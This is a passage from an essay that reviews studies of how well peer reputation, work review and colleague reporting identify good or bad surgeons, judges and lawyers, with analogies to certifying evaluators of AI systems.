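Studies since then have given mixed results. In *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, Wang, Wilder and colleagues (2024) had 24 urologists score video clips of colleagues removing kidney tumours with a surgical robot. Among the ten surgeons with enough patients to analyse, each extra point in skill score was associated with an 8.2-percentage-point lower share of patients with cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue, and a 5.7-point lower readmission rate. But the higher-rated surgeons more often cut off the kidney's blood supply for over half an hour, which is normally a bad sign. Wang and colleagues suggest that other doctors may refer harder cases to them. The higher-rated surgeons also operated more often, so practice could again explain their better results.

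*Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes* (Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues, 2026) found no link between skill scores and postoperative outcomes in 164 robotic operations on the stomach, oesophagus, liver and pancreas. At least two trained experts scored a video of each operation. Outcomes varied, with about half the patients having complications, but the scores hardly did. On a scale from 5 to 25 they averaged 19.9, with a standard deviation of 0.86, which makes it hard to separate good operations from bad ones. The analysis also adjusted for how long each operation took. Less skilled surgeons tend to be slower, so this adjustment may have removed part of the effect of skill.

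All the surgeons in the Michigan, Illinois and kidney studies volunteered. In the kidney programme, 14 of more than 150 urologists sent in videos. Surgeons who expected poor scores probably didn't volunteer, so these studies show little about how peers would score the worst surgeons. If anything, their absence should make the link between scores and results look weaker than it is.

### Voting for the best doctors

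Hartz, Pulido and Kuhn (1997), in *Are the best coronary artery bypass surgeons identified by physician surveys?*, tested reputation ratings of heart surgeons in New York, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. One national and five city surveys had asked physicians to name the best doctors, and 31 of the surgeons were on the resulting lists. The study compared their mortality ratios with those of 243 other surgeons who did more than a minimal number of operations. The mortality ratio is the number of patients who died divided by the number expected from how sick the patients were, so a lower ratio is better.

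The "best" surgeons had a ratio of 0.98 over 10,722 patients, and the others had 0.96 over 74,854. The ratio varied far more with caseload, from 1.34 for surgeons with the fewest operations to 0.87 for those with more than 400 in three years.

The study was large enough to rule out a big advantage for the listed surgeons, but not a small one. If about 3 percent of patients died, which was typical of the operation at the time, chance could hide a death rate up to about 9 percent lower than the other surgeons'. Famous surgeons may also attract patients who are sicker in ways the records don't show, which would mask some of their skill. And survey respondents were asked to name only the best doctors, so the study doesn't show whether doctors know which of their colleagues are dangerous.

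To explain the result, Hartz said in a University of Iowa press release that such surveys mostly reflect status, which comes from a doctor's position and from ability as a lecturer, researcher or administrator. *Prestige of training programs and experience of bypass surgeons* (1999) supports him with data on 275 heart surgeons in the same three states. Surgeons who had trained at a prestigious hospital were more likely to get on a "best doctor" list, but such training was not associated with lower patient mortality. Surgeons with more years of experience were also more likely to get on a list, but their patients had higher mortality.

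These surveys have since become a big business. Castle Connolly (2026) names more than 72,000 American "Top Doctors", whom it selects by peer nomination and a subsequent check of their achievements. *Provider attributes correlation analysis to their referral frequency and awards* finds that Castle Connolly awards tend to go to doctors with more than ten years of experience who work at larger organisations, which fits Hartz's account. Doctors cannot buy a place on the list, but they can reportedly pay for a better profile or a plaque, according to *Gender distribution of Top Doctors in otolaryngology-head and neck surgery*. The same paper notes that no research has shown better clinical outcomes for listed doctors. Another list, Super Doctors, states in a disclaimer that it does not claim its doctors give better care than anyone else with a licence (reproduced in the Society for Vascular Surgery's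 *I Am America's Top Doctor*).

Later studies of Castle Connolly's list have compared it with patients' online ratings instead of medical results. *The Validity of Online Patient Ratings of Physicians* (McGrath, Priestley and colleagues, 2018) collected reviews of 41,104 doctors in ten US cities, 1,142 of them on the list. Overall, patients rated listed and unlisted doctors about the same. Listed doctors were rated higher in four mostly office-based fields: family medicine, internal medicine, paediatrics and allergy. *Coverage, Traits, and Geographic Distribution of Online Surgeon Reviews* (Geng, Riveros and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison for 201,154 American surgeons and found that listed surgeons were rated slightly higher. On the website Healthgrades, for example, their median rating was 4.36, compared with 4.20 for unlisted surgeons.

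Neither comparison shows whether the listed doctors are better, since patients may like the same confident, well-known doctors that colleagues do. Patients' ratings are a particularly weak measure of surgeons' quality. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* reports almost no correlation (−0.06) between 614 heart surgeons' online ratings and their patients' death rates.

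Castle Connolly nevertheless cites a study in the "Journal of Medical Research" as evidence that its directory identifies good care more reliably than patient reviews do. The description fits a paper by McGrath and colleagues in the Interactive Journal of Medical Research. If Castle Connolly means that study, its argument is circular, because McGrath and colleagues assumed that the peer list was right and used it to test the patients' ratings.

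### Complaints, lawsuits and referrals

Colleagues also see how a surgeon behaves, which an operation video does not show. Two 2019 studies linked such observations to harm. In both, the observers included nurses and other staff as well as doctors, so the evidence is broader than strict peer rating.

Cooper and colleagues studied 13,653 patients of 202 surgeons at two academic medical centres. For each operation, they counted the reports that hospital staff had filed about the surgeon in the previous three years for unprofessional behaviour, such as disrespect towards colleagues or disregard for safety procedures. Complications followed 10.7 percent of operations by surgeons with no reports and 14.1 percent of those by surgeons with four or more.

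The gap shrank after adjustment for the patients' health and the type of operation. Compared with surgeons who had no reports, the complication rate was 14.3 percent higher in relative terms for surgeons with one to three reports and 11.9 percent higher for those with four or more. The result was on the border of statistical significance, and complications did not rise steadily with the number of reports. Rudeness may cause complications by making a team afraid to speak up. But surgeons who take on stressful, risky cases may lose their tempers more often and also have worse results. The absence of reports is weak evidence of good conduct, since many people who see a colleague misbehave do not report it.

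Lagoo et al. compared coworkers' ratings of 264 surgeons with the malpractice claims against them. Surgeons with the worst ratings on certain kinds of behaviour, such as snapping at others when frustrated, had faced more claims. This links the ratings to an outcome outside the hospital, but not necessarily to skill. Patients sue over how a doctor behaved towards them as well as over what went wrong, and a surgeon who snaps at nurses probably snaps at patients too. Coworkers may also have heard about a surgeon's past lawsuits before rating them.

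Colleagues can also judge the same outcome differently depending on the doctor's gender. In *Interpreting Signals in the Labor Market*, the economist Heather Sarsons used records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, to see how doctors' referrals to a surgeon changed after one of the surgeon's patients died. Referrals fell much more when the surgeon was a woman. After an unusually good outcome, they rose more when the surgeon was a man. Doctors who had a bad experience with a female surgeon also became less willing to refer patients to other women in her specialty, but Sarsons found no such effect for men.

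A referral is a reputation rating that affects a patient's health, so these doctors had strong reason to judge correctly. They still judged men and women by different standards. A survey of their opinions would have the same bias, however many raters took part. Raters of an anonymous operation video cannot make this mistake, because the camera is inside the patient and they cannot tell whether the surgeon is a man or a woman.

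### Why watching the work helps

Video scores are informative about technical skill, but national reputation is little or no guide to it. This is probably because most physicians who vote in a survey have never watched the surgeon operate, so they judge from things they can see at a distance, such as a famous hospital, a long career or a good lecture. The video raters watched the surgery itself and didn't know the surgeon's name.

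None of these studies collected both kinds of rating for the same surgeons and compared them with the same outcomes. Hartz's voters were also a poor sample of the people who might know how good a surgeon is. An anaesthetist who works with a surgeon every week may judge her very accurately, and a confidential survey limited to such close colleagues could do much better than a national poll. The Cooper and Lagoo results weakly support this, since their informants worked alongside the surgeons.

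For AI evaluators, the nearest thing to an operation video is the full record of a test: the instructions given to the model, the tools it had, its output and how the evaluator scored it. Reviewers could assess this record without seeing the evaluator's name. The sleeve results suggest that they should assess each kind of work separately, because an evaluator who is good at testing whether a model can hack into networks may be mediocre at testing whether it deceives its users.

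Blind review of work would do much less to establish integrity than skill. The Michigan surgeons chose their own videos, and the scores still predicted complications, because a clumsy surgeon cannot become skilful for one recording. But a dishonest evaluator can submit a file from a job where nobody asked her to hide anything, and it will look exactly like an honest evaluator's work.

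## Outcome studies of highly rated lawyers and judges

A certifier can learn little about honesty from blind review of a work sample, so it would also have to ask colleagues about character. The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US lawyers' organisation, has done this for presidents' candidates for federal judgeships since 1948. Those appointed serve for life, and higher courts review many of their decisions, so researchers can compare the ABA's grades with what the judges did later.

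### How the ABA grades a nominee

A committee of 15 lawyers grades the nominees, and the American Bar Association's *Standing Committee on the Federal Judiciary* (2009) describes its procedure. One member, usually from the region with the vacancy, reads the nominee's legal writing, checks disciplinary records and interviews judges and lawyers who know the nominee's work, including lawyers who have opposed the nominee in court. Bay (2025), writing as the ABA's president, says there are usually forty or more interviews.

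Interviewees give their opinion of the nominee's integrity, competence and judicial temperament (qualities such as patience, courtesy and open-mindedness), and they must explain the basis for it. The committee ignores anonymous comments. Its members know who made each comment but don't share that information with anyone outside the committee.

Near the end, the investigator meets the nominee and discusses the criticisms. If she cannot raise one without exposing its source, she must drop it, and the other members never hear it. This protects nominees from accusations they can't answer, but it may exclude some of the most important evidence. For example, if a nominee misled a court and only one junior colleague knew, raising the complaint would identify that colleague.

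The committee gives its top grade, "Well Qualified", to nominees who are at the top of the profession in their area and have outstanding ability and the highest reputation for integrity. "Qualified" nominees meet the committee's standards on all three criteria, and "Not Qualified" nominees fail at least one. When an investigator intends to recommend "Not Qualified", a second investigator normally repeats the investigation independently. The members then vote separately, and the majority decides the rating.

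This is far more thorough than Martindale-Hubbell's online survey, and a nominee's friends have less influence on it. But the members all base their votes on the same report, usually by one investigator, so their votes are not 14 or 15 independent ratings. If the investigator talked to the wrong people or misunderstood them, a unanimous vote would not reveal the mistake.

### Grades and later reversals

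In *How Judicial Qualification Ratings May Disadvantage Minority and Female Candidates*, Sen (2014) tested whether the grades predict how often higher courts overturn a judge's decisions. Judges with poor grades were no more likely to be reversed than judges with the best ones. She analysed 1,770 nominations from 1960 to 2012 to the district courts, where federal trials take place, according to the University of Rochester's summary of the study, *Women, minority judicial nominees receive lower ratings*.

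The grades did differ by race and sex. Sen compared nominees with similar education and experience who were chosen by the same president. According to the university, Black nominees were 42 percentage points less likely than white ones to get a high rating, and women were 19 points less likely than men. *Is Justice Really Blind?* (Sen 2015) reports a racial gap of only 18 points among 1,653 confirmed district judges, of whom 59 percent of white judges and 41 percent of Black judges had one of the top grades. Matching similar nominees may have widened the gap, or the university may have misdescribed a change in odds as percentage points.

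In a broadcast on Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2014), the ABA's president at the time objected that Sen had paid too little attention to trial experience, which the committee values highly. Sen replied that she had taken it into account and still found the gaps. Other critics suspected that the gap came from older appointments, made when Black lawyers had less access to good law schools and jobs. Sen (2014) answers in *How Minority Judicial Candidates Have Changed, but the ABA Ratings Gap Has Not* that minority nominees' credentials have changed over time while the gap has persisted.

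The result on reversals is weaker evidence against the ABA than it looks. Only about 1 percent of the confirmed judges had been graded "Not Qualified", or roughly 17 people over almost half a century. They were also unusual because a president had nominated them and the Senate had confirmed them despite the grade. The worst candidates probably never became judges, so they have no reversals to count. The study provides much stronger evidence about the difference between "Qualified" and "Well Qualified", because nearly all judges have one of those grades. That difference apparently doesn't predict reversals.

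Forty confidential interviews may reveal that a nominee bullies staff or drinks at work, and neither would necessarily lead a higher court to overturn a ruling. An article in the Washington Monthly therefore went too far when it concluded from Sen's result that the ABA has no private information about the true quality of judges.

### What random case assignment adds

Reversal rates have a big advantage over most measures of legal work because district judges do not choose their cases. Courts assign cases roughly at random within each district, so two judges in the same courthouse should get about equally difficult cases on average. Cases differ a great deal between districts. In Sen's 2015 data on 1,054 judges, the appointing president and the judge's race together explained about 1 percent of the variation in reversal rates. Adding the district where the judge sat raised this to 48 percent.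 A difference in reversal rates between a judge in Alaska and one in southern California would therefore mostly reflect their districts.

Random assignment does not remove every problem, because the losing side decides whether to appeal, and some lawyers may be quicker to appeal decisions by judges they don't respect. A reversal is also another judge's opinion, and a judge who takes a bold position on an unsettled question may be reversed without having been careless.

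The higher courts may share the raters' prejudices. Sen found that they reversed about 31 percent of white judges' appealed decisions and 34 percent of Black judges'. In a separate set of published cases, the gap was about 10 percentage points. It persisted when she controlled for ABA grades and professional experience, and it was no larger when the appeal panels were more conservative. She considers unconscious bias among appeal judges a possible cause but cannot prove it. Earlier work by Epstein, Landes and Posner had found no link between minority status and reversal. If both the ABA's interviewees and the appeal judges underrate Black judges, the grades could seem to predict reversals even if they measured only that prejudice.

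A test of AI evaluators would have the same problem. If other evaluators both rated a candidate and judged whether her past results had held up, the rating and the judgment could agree because both reflected the same people's opinion of her. A recheck of her tests by someone who did not know whose they were would be a better measure.

### The dispute over political bias

Republicans have long accused the ABA of favouring Democrats' nominees. Most studies find a gap in ratings that favours Democrats' nominees to the courts of appeals, which sit just below the Supreme Court, but little or no gap for the district courts.

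| Study | Nominees | Difference by party |
|---|---|---|
| Lindgren (2001) | 108 confirmed to the courts of appeals, 1989–2000 | Large among those who had never been judges; none in Republicans' disfavour among those who had |
| *Bias and the Bar* | Courts of appeals, 1977–2008 | Republicans rated lower |
| Lott (2013) | Both levels | Republicans rated lower for the courts of appeals only |
| Sen (2014) | 1,770 district nominations, 1960–2012 | None |
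| Sieja (2023) | Courts of appeals, 1958–2020 | Depends partly on the investigator's party |

*Examining the American Bar Association's Ratings of Nominees to the U.S. Courts* (Lindgren, 2001) compares the ratings of judges appointed by the first President Bush, a Republican, with those of judges appointed by President Clinton, a Democrat. Among appointees who had never been judges, 20 of Clinton's 31 got the top grade, a unanimous "Well Qualified", compared with 3 of Bush's 18. The odds of getting the top grade were 9.1 times as high for Clinton's appointees, and 10.5 times as high after controlling for legal practice, elite law school, law review and a federal clerkship. In Lindgren's model, a lawyer with all of these credentials had a 60 percent chance of the top grade as a Clinton appointee and a 13 percent chance as a Bush appointee.

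The size of the effect is very uncertain because the estimate rests on only 49 people. Lindgren argues that statistical significance is irrelevant because he had data on every confirmed appointee. But if the appointees are treated as a sample of the committee's behavior, the standard error in his simplest model implies a range of about 2 to 43 for the odds ratio. He also had no measure of integrity or temperament, and he studied only nominees who were confirmed. The Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, collected the data, though Lindgren checked over 70 percent of it against other sources. Vidmar and Saks (2001) published a critique the same year, *A Flawed Search for Bias in the American Bar Association's Ratings*.

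Bush's appointees who had already been judges did about as well as Clinton's, or slightly better. Interviewees can point to a judge's record, but they have to predict how a practising lawyer would perform on the bench, and predictions leave more room for political sympathy. Most AI evaluators lack a standard credential or a long public record, so there would be the same room for personal loyalties to affect their ratings.

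*Bias and the Bar*, by Smelcer, Steigerwalt and Vining, matched nominees of the two parties who had similar qualifications and also found lower grades for Republicans. The ABA Journal reported on an early version and noted that the gap was between "Well Qualified" and "Qualified". The researchers found no significant difference in "Not Qualified" grades. *Where One Sits Affects Where Others Stand* (2014), a later paper by the same researchers, compares the two levels of court and suggests that the ABA looks for different qualifications in district judges because they have less influence on policy.

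Lott (2013), in *ABA ratings*, reports that the oldest Republican nominees to the courts of appeals got the highest grades of their party, but that the pattern was reversed among Democrats. Qualifications don't easily explain this difference, because if age simply stood for experience, it should have helped nominees of both parties. One explanation is that raters were more generous to opponents who would soon retire and to allies who would stay.

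The investigator may be part of the cause. *How You Rate Depends on Who Investigates* (Sieja 2023) found that Democratic nominees were most likely to get the top grade when a fellow Democrat led the investigation. For Republicans, the investigator's party made no difference in the full data, but when Sieja matched similar nominees within each party, both groups seemed to benefit about equally from an investigator of their own party. The study cannot rule out that investigators of different parties were assigned different kinds of nominees. Still, a certification body could easily guard against this possible bias by appointing two investigators with different loyalties to every case, rather than adding a second only when the first recommends rejection.

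### The Justice Department's break with the ABA

In May 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told the ABA that nominees would no longer sign waivers giving it access to their bar records, answer its questionnaires or sit for interviews (Bondi, 2025). She wrote that its ratings "invariably and demonstrably" favour Democrats' nominees. The research supports a weaker charge, since several of the studies found no partisan gap in ratings for district judges or for people who had already served as judges.

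Bay pointed out in reply that at least 96.9 percent of rated nominees in each administration of the past two decades had been graded "Qualified" or better. This does not answer that weaker charge well, because a committee can pass almost everyone and still favour one party when it gives out the top grade, which is where the researchers found the gap.

The high pass rate also understates the committee's influence, because some presidents sent names to the ABA before announcing them, and a bad grade could then quietly end a candidacy. The University of Rochester counts 14 "Not Qualified" grades during the Obama administration up to the time of Sen's study, nine for women and eight for minority candidates. If Sen is right that the grades are biased, some good candidates probably received them.

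The committee continued to rate nominees despite having less information. Nomination Notes' *The ABA's more limited access to judicial nominees begs a question*, a critical 2025 account, reports that some potential interviewees had been told not to talk to the committee. Some nominees got no rating because of "insufficient information". Two nominees who graduated from law school in 2015 and 2016 were rated "Well Qualified" by most of the committee, although its guideline is at least 12 years of legal practice. When the account was written, the committee had rated nobody "Not Qualified" that year, compared with ten nominees in Trump's first term. This may be because the nominees were better, because the committee had too little evidence to fail anyone, or because it had become wary of another fight.

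The ABA committee did give a unanimous "Not Qualified" rating in December 2026, to James Sullivan, a Texas Supreme Court justice nominated to a district court (Persky, 2026, *Judicial candidate receives 'not qualified' rating by ABA committee, citing alleged altercation*). The committee cited an alleged physical altercation with a subordinate and repeated reports of excessive drinking in professional settings. Its two investigations involved more than 120 judges and lawyers, according to *Judiciary Committee Democrats dispute Grassley's characterization of findings* (McNeil, 2026). Both investigators contacted Sullivan, but he did not respond.

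Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, called the allegations false in a rebuttal published on December 7. His staff had interviewed Sullivan and a court official, who both described a wrestling match between them as friendly and consensual. The ABA has not confirmed that this was the incident it meant, and Democratic staff who took part in the interviews reject Grassley's account of them. Sullivan disputes the concerns about his drinking.

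Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the ABA promised its sources confidentiality and will not name the subordinate. A certifier of AI evaluators would face the same problem the first time it rejected a well-connected applicant. The certifier could let a small independent panel read the full file in confidence and say whether the evidence supports the decision. The ABA has no such panel, so people who distrust the committee have no reason to accept its word.

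Confidential interviews can produce specific evidence about integrity, which the doctors' questionnaires rarely did. In Trump's first term, the committee reported that interviews about one Oklahoma nominee had revealed overbilling of clients and improper contact with opposing parties, among other concerns. The nominee later withdrew. But confidentiality does not make everyone frank. An investigator of another nominee, Steven Grasz, found lawyers of all political parties unusually afraid of the consequences of speaking frankly, because of Grasz's ties to powerful politicians in his state.

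### Commercial ratings and lawyers' results

Martindale-Hubbell, Super Lawyers and Best Lawyers rate far more people than the ABA does, but no well-known study links their ratings to discipline, malpractice claims or case results. A more obscure study may exist. Without such a study, a top rating is mainly evidence of a lawyer's reputation.

A study of whether highly rated lawyers get better results would be hard to do well. Clients choose their lawyers, and a famous lawyer may attract both the richest clients and the most desperate ones. Most civil cases settle, often on secret terms, and a million-dollar settlement may be a good result in one case and a bad one in another. The rating can also affect the result directly. If an opponent offers more money because he fears a highly rated lawyer, her rating will seem to have predicted her success even if she is no better than average.

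Studying public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, avoids some of these problems because some offices assign cases at random. In *The Luck of the Draw*, Abrams and Yoon (2007) studied randomly assigned felony cases in Las Vegas. Defenders with ten years in the office got their clients 17 percent less time behind bars on average than defenders in their first year. The law school a defender had attended made no significant difference, although a lawyer's reputation depends a lot on it.

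In Philadelphia, one in five poor defendants charged with murder went to the public defenders' office and the rest to court-appointed private lawyers. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, found that the public defenders reduced the conviction rate by 19 percent and the expected time in prison by 24 percent compared with the appointed lawyers. Lawyers clearly differ in ways that matter to clients and that a good rating could detect. The next step would be to have public defenders rate one another confidentially and compare the ratings with the results of randomly assigned cases.

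AI evaluators could be tested in a similar way. A certifier could randomly assign them systems, including some with dangerous abilities or flaws it already knew about, and count how many of these each evaluator found. Developers would have no say in who tested what, so an evaluator could not improve her record by taking easy jobs.

### Reviewing lawyers' files

The main example of work review in law is in legal aid, where the government pays for lawyers for people who can't afford them and can therefore demand to see the files. In England and Wales, experienced practitioners read a sample of a firm's files and grade its work from 1 (excellence) to 5 (failure in performance), with 3 as the threshold of competence. Avrom Sherr led the development of the method at the University of London, and Alan Paterson did similar work for legal aid in Scotland.

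A file shows what the client wanted, what advice the lawyer gave and whether she missed a deadline or an argument. Reviewers can therefore assess her work even in a case she lost through no fault of her own, which they couldn't do from her win rate. But they depend on what she wrote down, so they may miss good advice she gave by telephone or a poor interview that a tidy file doesn't reveal.

In *Contesting Professionalism*, Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson (2003) used file review to compare solicitors with advisers from non-profit agencies, most of whom were not lawyers. Both groups advised people under legal aid contracts on matters such as welfare benefits, debt and housing. The non-lawyers spent more time on their cases and cost more, but their work got higher marks and their clients got better results. The researchers concluded that specialisation predicts quality better than professional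 status.

The comparison was not randomized, and the extra hours may explain part of the difference. Even so, it is a reason not to certify AI evaluators by their degrees or former employers. A rating by reputation would probably have put the solicitors first, but judging by the files, less prestigious people who did the same kind of work every day did better.

### From secret soundings to structured references

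English barristers compete for the title of King's Counsel (Queen's Counsel until 2022), which marks them as leading advocates and usually lets them charge more. Until 2003, the Lord Chancellor, a government minister, recommended candidates after his officials had consulted judges and senior lawyers in confidence. Critics called these consultations "secret soundings". The Law Society, which represents solicitors, refused to take part from 1999. It objected that the system favoured people the judges already knew, and candidates could hardly answer criticism without knowing its source and basis.

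The old system had serious defenders. Sir Leonard Peach, a former commissioner for public appointments, reviewed it for the government in 1999 and thought its procedures compared well with others in the public sector, though he recommended changes and independent oversight. The defenders' best argument was that judges see advocates at work every day and will be frank about them only in confidence. The Office of Fair Trading, the competition authority, objected on different grounds in 2001, questioning whether the title was of much use to clients.

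The government suspended appointments in 2003, and an independent panel with lay members made its first selection in 2006. The panel kept confidential references but changed how they work. Applicants list about a dozen substantial recent cases and name judges, fellow lawyers and clients who saw them in those cases. The panel decides which of these people to ask, and they must give examples of how the applicant met set standards, including one for integrity. The panel then interviews promising applicants.

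The new procedure bases each opinion on work the referee has seen, which should reduce the influence of rumour. But applicants still have some control over who might be asked, because they choose which cases to list. A barrister who behaved badly in one case can leave it out, just as a surgeon can send in her best video. The panel could prevent this by picking some of the cases itself from court records.

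There is no well-known evidence that the new system selects better advocates than the old one. Comparing win rates before and after 2006 would not help much, because leading advocates do not get their cases at random. A better test would have reviewers read written arguments by successful and unsuccessful applicants without knowing who wrote them or which applicants succeeded.

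## Surveys and disciplinary records on reporting bad colleagues

References like those the King's Counsel panel collects help only if referees pass on the damaging things they know. Colleagues often know such things. For example, patients tend to have more complications when hospital staff have reported their surgeon's behaviour. It is harder to measure how often colleagues tell someone who can act on what they know, because there is no record when someone stays silent. The evidence comes from surveys that ask doctors what they did, counts of reports to disciplinary bodies, and a few court cases.

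### Doctors who knew about a colleague

DesRoches, Rao and colleagues (2010), in *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues*, surveyed a random sample of American doctors in seven specialties. Of 2,938 eligible doctors, 1,891 answered. Seventeen percent (309) said that in the past three years they had direct personal knowledge of a colleague who was incompetent or was impaired, for example by alcohol or illness, in their own hospital, group or practice. Of these 309, 67 percent said they had reported the most recent case to a hospital, professional society or other authority.

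The real share is probably lower, since some doctors won't admit to having kept quiet. But some of the colleagues may have been competent. A comment in NEJM Clinician points out that incompetence in medicine is not always clear, and a doctor who is unsure may have good reason not to report a colleague.

Colleagues who know about a bad doctor don't decide independently whether to report. If they did, and each reported two times out of three, the chance that three colleagues would all stay silent would be only about 4 percent. The most common reason for silence, given by 19 percent, was the belief that someone else was taking care of the problem, and three colleagues can easily believe that about one another. Another 15 percent thought nothing would happen as a result, and 12 percent feared retribution. These figures understate how common the reasons were among silent doctors, because they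 are shares of all 309 doctors, of whom only about 105 had not reported the latest case.

Doctors in hospitals and medical schools reported about three-quarters of the time, compared with 44 percent of those who worked alone or with one partner. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that doctors in small practices may not know the procedure, or may fear losing referrals from other doctors. Graduates of foreign medical schools reported less often than graduates of American ones (45 versus 73 percent), and doctors from underrepresented minorities less often than others (47 versus 68 percent), though only 27 minority doctors had a case to report. Both groups may have felt more exposed to retaliation. Many AI evaluators also work in small organisations and rely on one another for jobs and introductions, so their reporting rate may be closer to that of doctors in small practices.

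Doctors' opinions about reporting colleagues are weak evidence of whether they actually report them. In an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, published in 2007, 96 percent of doctors agreed that they should report impaired or incompetent colleagues, yet 45 percent of those who had encountered one had failed to do so at least once. Nearly all AI evaluators would presumably tell a certifier that they would report a dishonest colleague. Neither survey asked about dishonesty, which colleagues are less likely to witness than drunkenness or a botched operation.

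### Hospitals that never report

Sometimes an institution knows about a bad doctor and has to decide whether to warn others. Congress created the National Practitioner Data Bank in 1986 to stop doctors from escaping a bad record by moving to another state, and it opened in 1990. Hospitals must report a doctor when they restrict her privileges (permission to treat patients there) for more than 30 days over competence or conduct, or when she resigns while under investigation. Other hospitals check the Data Bank before they take her on. According to *Hoedt v. Vanderbilt* (2025), a federal case about the reporting duty, an entry is meant to prompt a closer look.

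By the end of 1993, about 75 percent of US hospitals had never reported anyone to the Data Bank. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found that the share was still almost 50 percent in December 2007. Gothamist's *She Felt 'Like a Human Septic Tank.'* (2023) gives the newest figure, from the federal agency that runs the Data Bank. Roughly 45 percent of hospitals had not submitted a single report on a doctor's privileges in 33 years. The share fell strikingly little in the last 16 of those years, given that a hospital leaves this group permanently when it files its first report.

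The American Hospital Association disputes that few reports mean danger for patients, and told Good Morning America that hospitals work on quality in many other ways. Size also partly explains why some hospitals have filed no reports. Singh, in *Are clinical privileges action reports to the NPDB linked with hospital characteristics?*, found that the odds of having filed a report were nine times as high for hospitals with at least 400 beds as for those with fewer than 100. A rural hospital with a dozen doctors may never have had a reason to restrict a doctor's privileges.

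But hospital size cannot explain why the total is so low. The government expected 5,000 hospital reports a year, and the average up to 2007 was 650. At the expected rate, a typical hospital would have filed about 14 reports in 17 years, and very few would have filed none. The actual average was just under two per hospital, and at that rate about 15 percent would have filed none by chance even if all hospitals were the same size. The forecast may have been too high, but we can't tell from the number of reports, because nobody knows how many doctors the hospitals should have reported.

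The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked more directly by reviewing files at five medical facilities for veterans. GAO's *Veterans Health Care* (2026) identified 104 doctors and other providers whose care had raised concerns between 2020 and 2024. The facilities reported 27 of them to state licensing boards. For seven others with documented problems, the facilities had not started deciding whether to report. Officials either said they had misread the policy or could give no reason. One facility put a provider on the wrong kind of suspension, so the provider's resignation during the investigation did not trigger a report. Five facilities are not a representative sample, but their files show that administrative mistakes, like loyalty or fear, can keep a bad record hidden.

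Some hospitals deliberately avoid the duty to report. Experts told Gothamist that hospitals keep suspensions under 30 days, or tip off a doctor to resign before an investigation opens. In one case that Gothamist reconstructed from court records, the medical director of a small Oklahoma hospital kept a private file of at least eight cases that had worried him, all involving the same obstetrician. After another patient suffered a serious injury, the director wrote to the obstetrician, telling him he would no longer do that type of operation there. Because the letter described this as a privilege the obstetrician had given up voluntarily, the hospital had nothing to report. The obstetrician soon resigned. According to a lawyer's later court filing, the hospital agreed to tell anyone who asked for a reference that he had left in good standing.

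A certifier who wrote to that hospital would have received a favourable reference and had no reason to doubt it. AI companies and evaluation firms could make similar agreements with departing staff, so a certifier would need applicants to release former employers from any promise of silence.

Some evidence supports doctors who think nothing will come of a report. Public Citizen (2011) found that state medical boards had taken no licensing action against 55 percent of 10,672 doctors whose privileges a hospital had revoked or restricted. Some of these cases may not have justified action against a licence. Still, a doctor who sees a colleague keep her licence after losing her privileges is unlikely to expect much from the next report.

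### Lawyers' duty to report lawyers

Nearly every US state has adopted some form of the ABA's Model Rule 8.3. Under the rule, a lawyer must tell the disciplinary authority when she knows that another lawyer has broken the professional rules in a way that raises a substantial question about his honesty, trustworthiness or fitness to practise. Suspicions and minor violations don't trigger the duty. Lawyers also don't have to report information protected by client confidentiality, which is a large exception because they learn much of what they know about other lawyers from their clients.

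The best-known enforcement of such a duty is *In re Himmel*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 1988. A lawyer, John Casey, had settled an injured woman's claim and kept her share, more than $23,000. She hired another lawyer, James Himmel, to get it back. Himmel negotiated an agreement under which Casey would pay her $75,000 and she would not start criminal, civil or disciplinary proceedings against him. Casey did not pay as agreed, so Himmel sued him and won a judgment. The Illinois Supreme Court suspended Himmel for a year because he had known about the theft and not reported it, even though he took no fee and his client had wanted her money back rather than to have Casey disbarred. It held that the information was not confidential because Himmel had discussed it with people other than his client.

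In Himmel's defense, his client had already lost her money once, and a promise of silence was useful to her. But as the court pointed out, that silence left Casey free to take other clients' money. A rule that forbids such bargains protects later victims but takes something useful away from the current one.

Illinois publishes unusually good figures on how often lawyers have reported other lawyers since then. The *2025 Annual Report* (2025) of the state's Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC) counts 416 reports by lawyers in 2025, which is 7.5 percent of all grievances and roughly one report for every 233 registered lawyers. The number of reports by lawyers has fallen by almost a third since 2016, although total grievances in 2025 were the highest in more than a decade.

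Lawyers' reports are much more likely than other people's to lead to formal charges. Dividing the commission's totals for 2010 to 2025 gives these rates:

| Source of the grievance | Grievances | Voted into formal complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 7,909 | 739 | 9.3% |
| Everyone else | 75,293 | 1,356 | 1.8% |

Lawyers can tell a serious violation from a disappointing result, which many clients can't do. But the high rate also suggests that lawyers report mainly when the evidence is strong and keep weaker suspicions to themselves, as the rule allows. The commission may also take a lawyer's complaint more seriously than a client's.

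The people who worked most closely with the accused rarely complained. In 2025 opposing lawyers brought 148 grievances, but lawyers' own firms and employers brought only 22. A firm that reports one of its partners risks lawsuits from clients and bad publicity, while an opponent who complains may gain from the trouble it causes. Many lawyers also have no close colleagues who could notice misconduct. The Illinois Supreme Court disciplined 63 lawyers in 2025, and 38 of them practised alone.

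Lawyers call the commission's ethics line about this duty more than any other subject, but enforcement is rare. The commission received 23 charges of failing to report misconduct in 2025, and none of the 48 formal complaints it filed that year included such a charge. These figures start 22 years after Himmel's suspension, so they cannot show whether it made lawyers more honest about one another. They also have the same gap as the Data Bank's figures, because nobody knows how many lawyers saw misconduct and did not report it.

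### Tom Girardi's reputation and his record

California had no such rule until 2023, when it adopted one because of the case of Tom Girardi, one of the state's most admired trial lawyers. He was famous for his part in the utility lawsuit dramatised in the film *Erin Brockovich*. He had been president of the invitation-only International Academy of Trial Lawyers, and Super Lawyers listed him. In 2003 he entered the Trial Lawyer Hall of Fame of the State Bar of California, which also investigates complaints against lawyers. It is unclear how Martindale-Hubbell graded him, so his case is evidence about professional esteem in general, not about that company's ratings.

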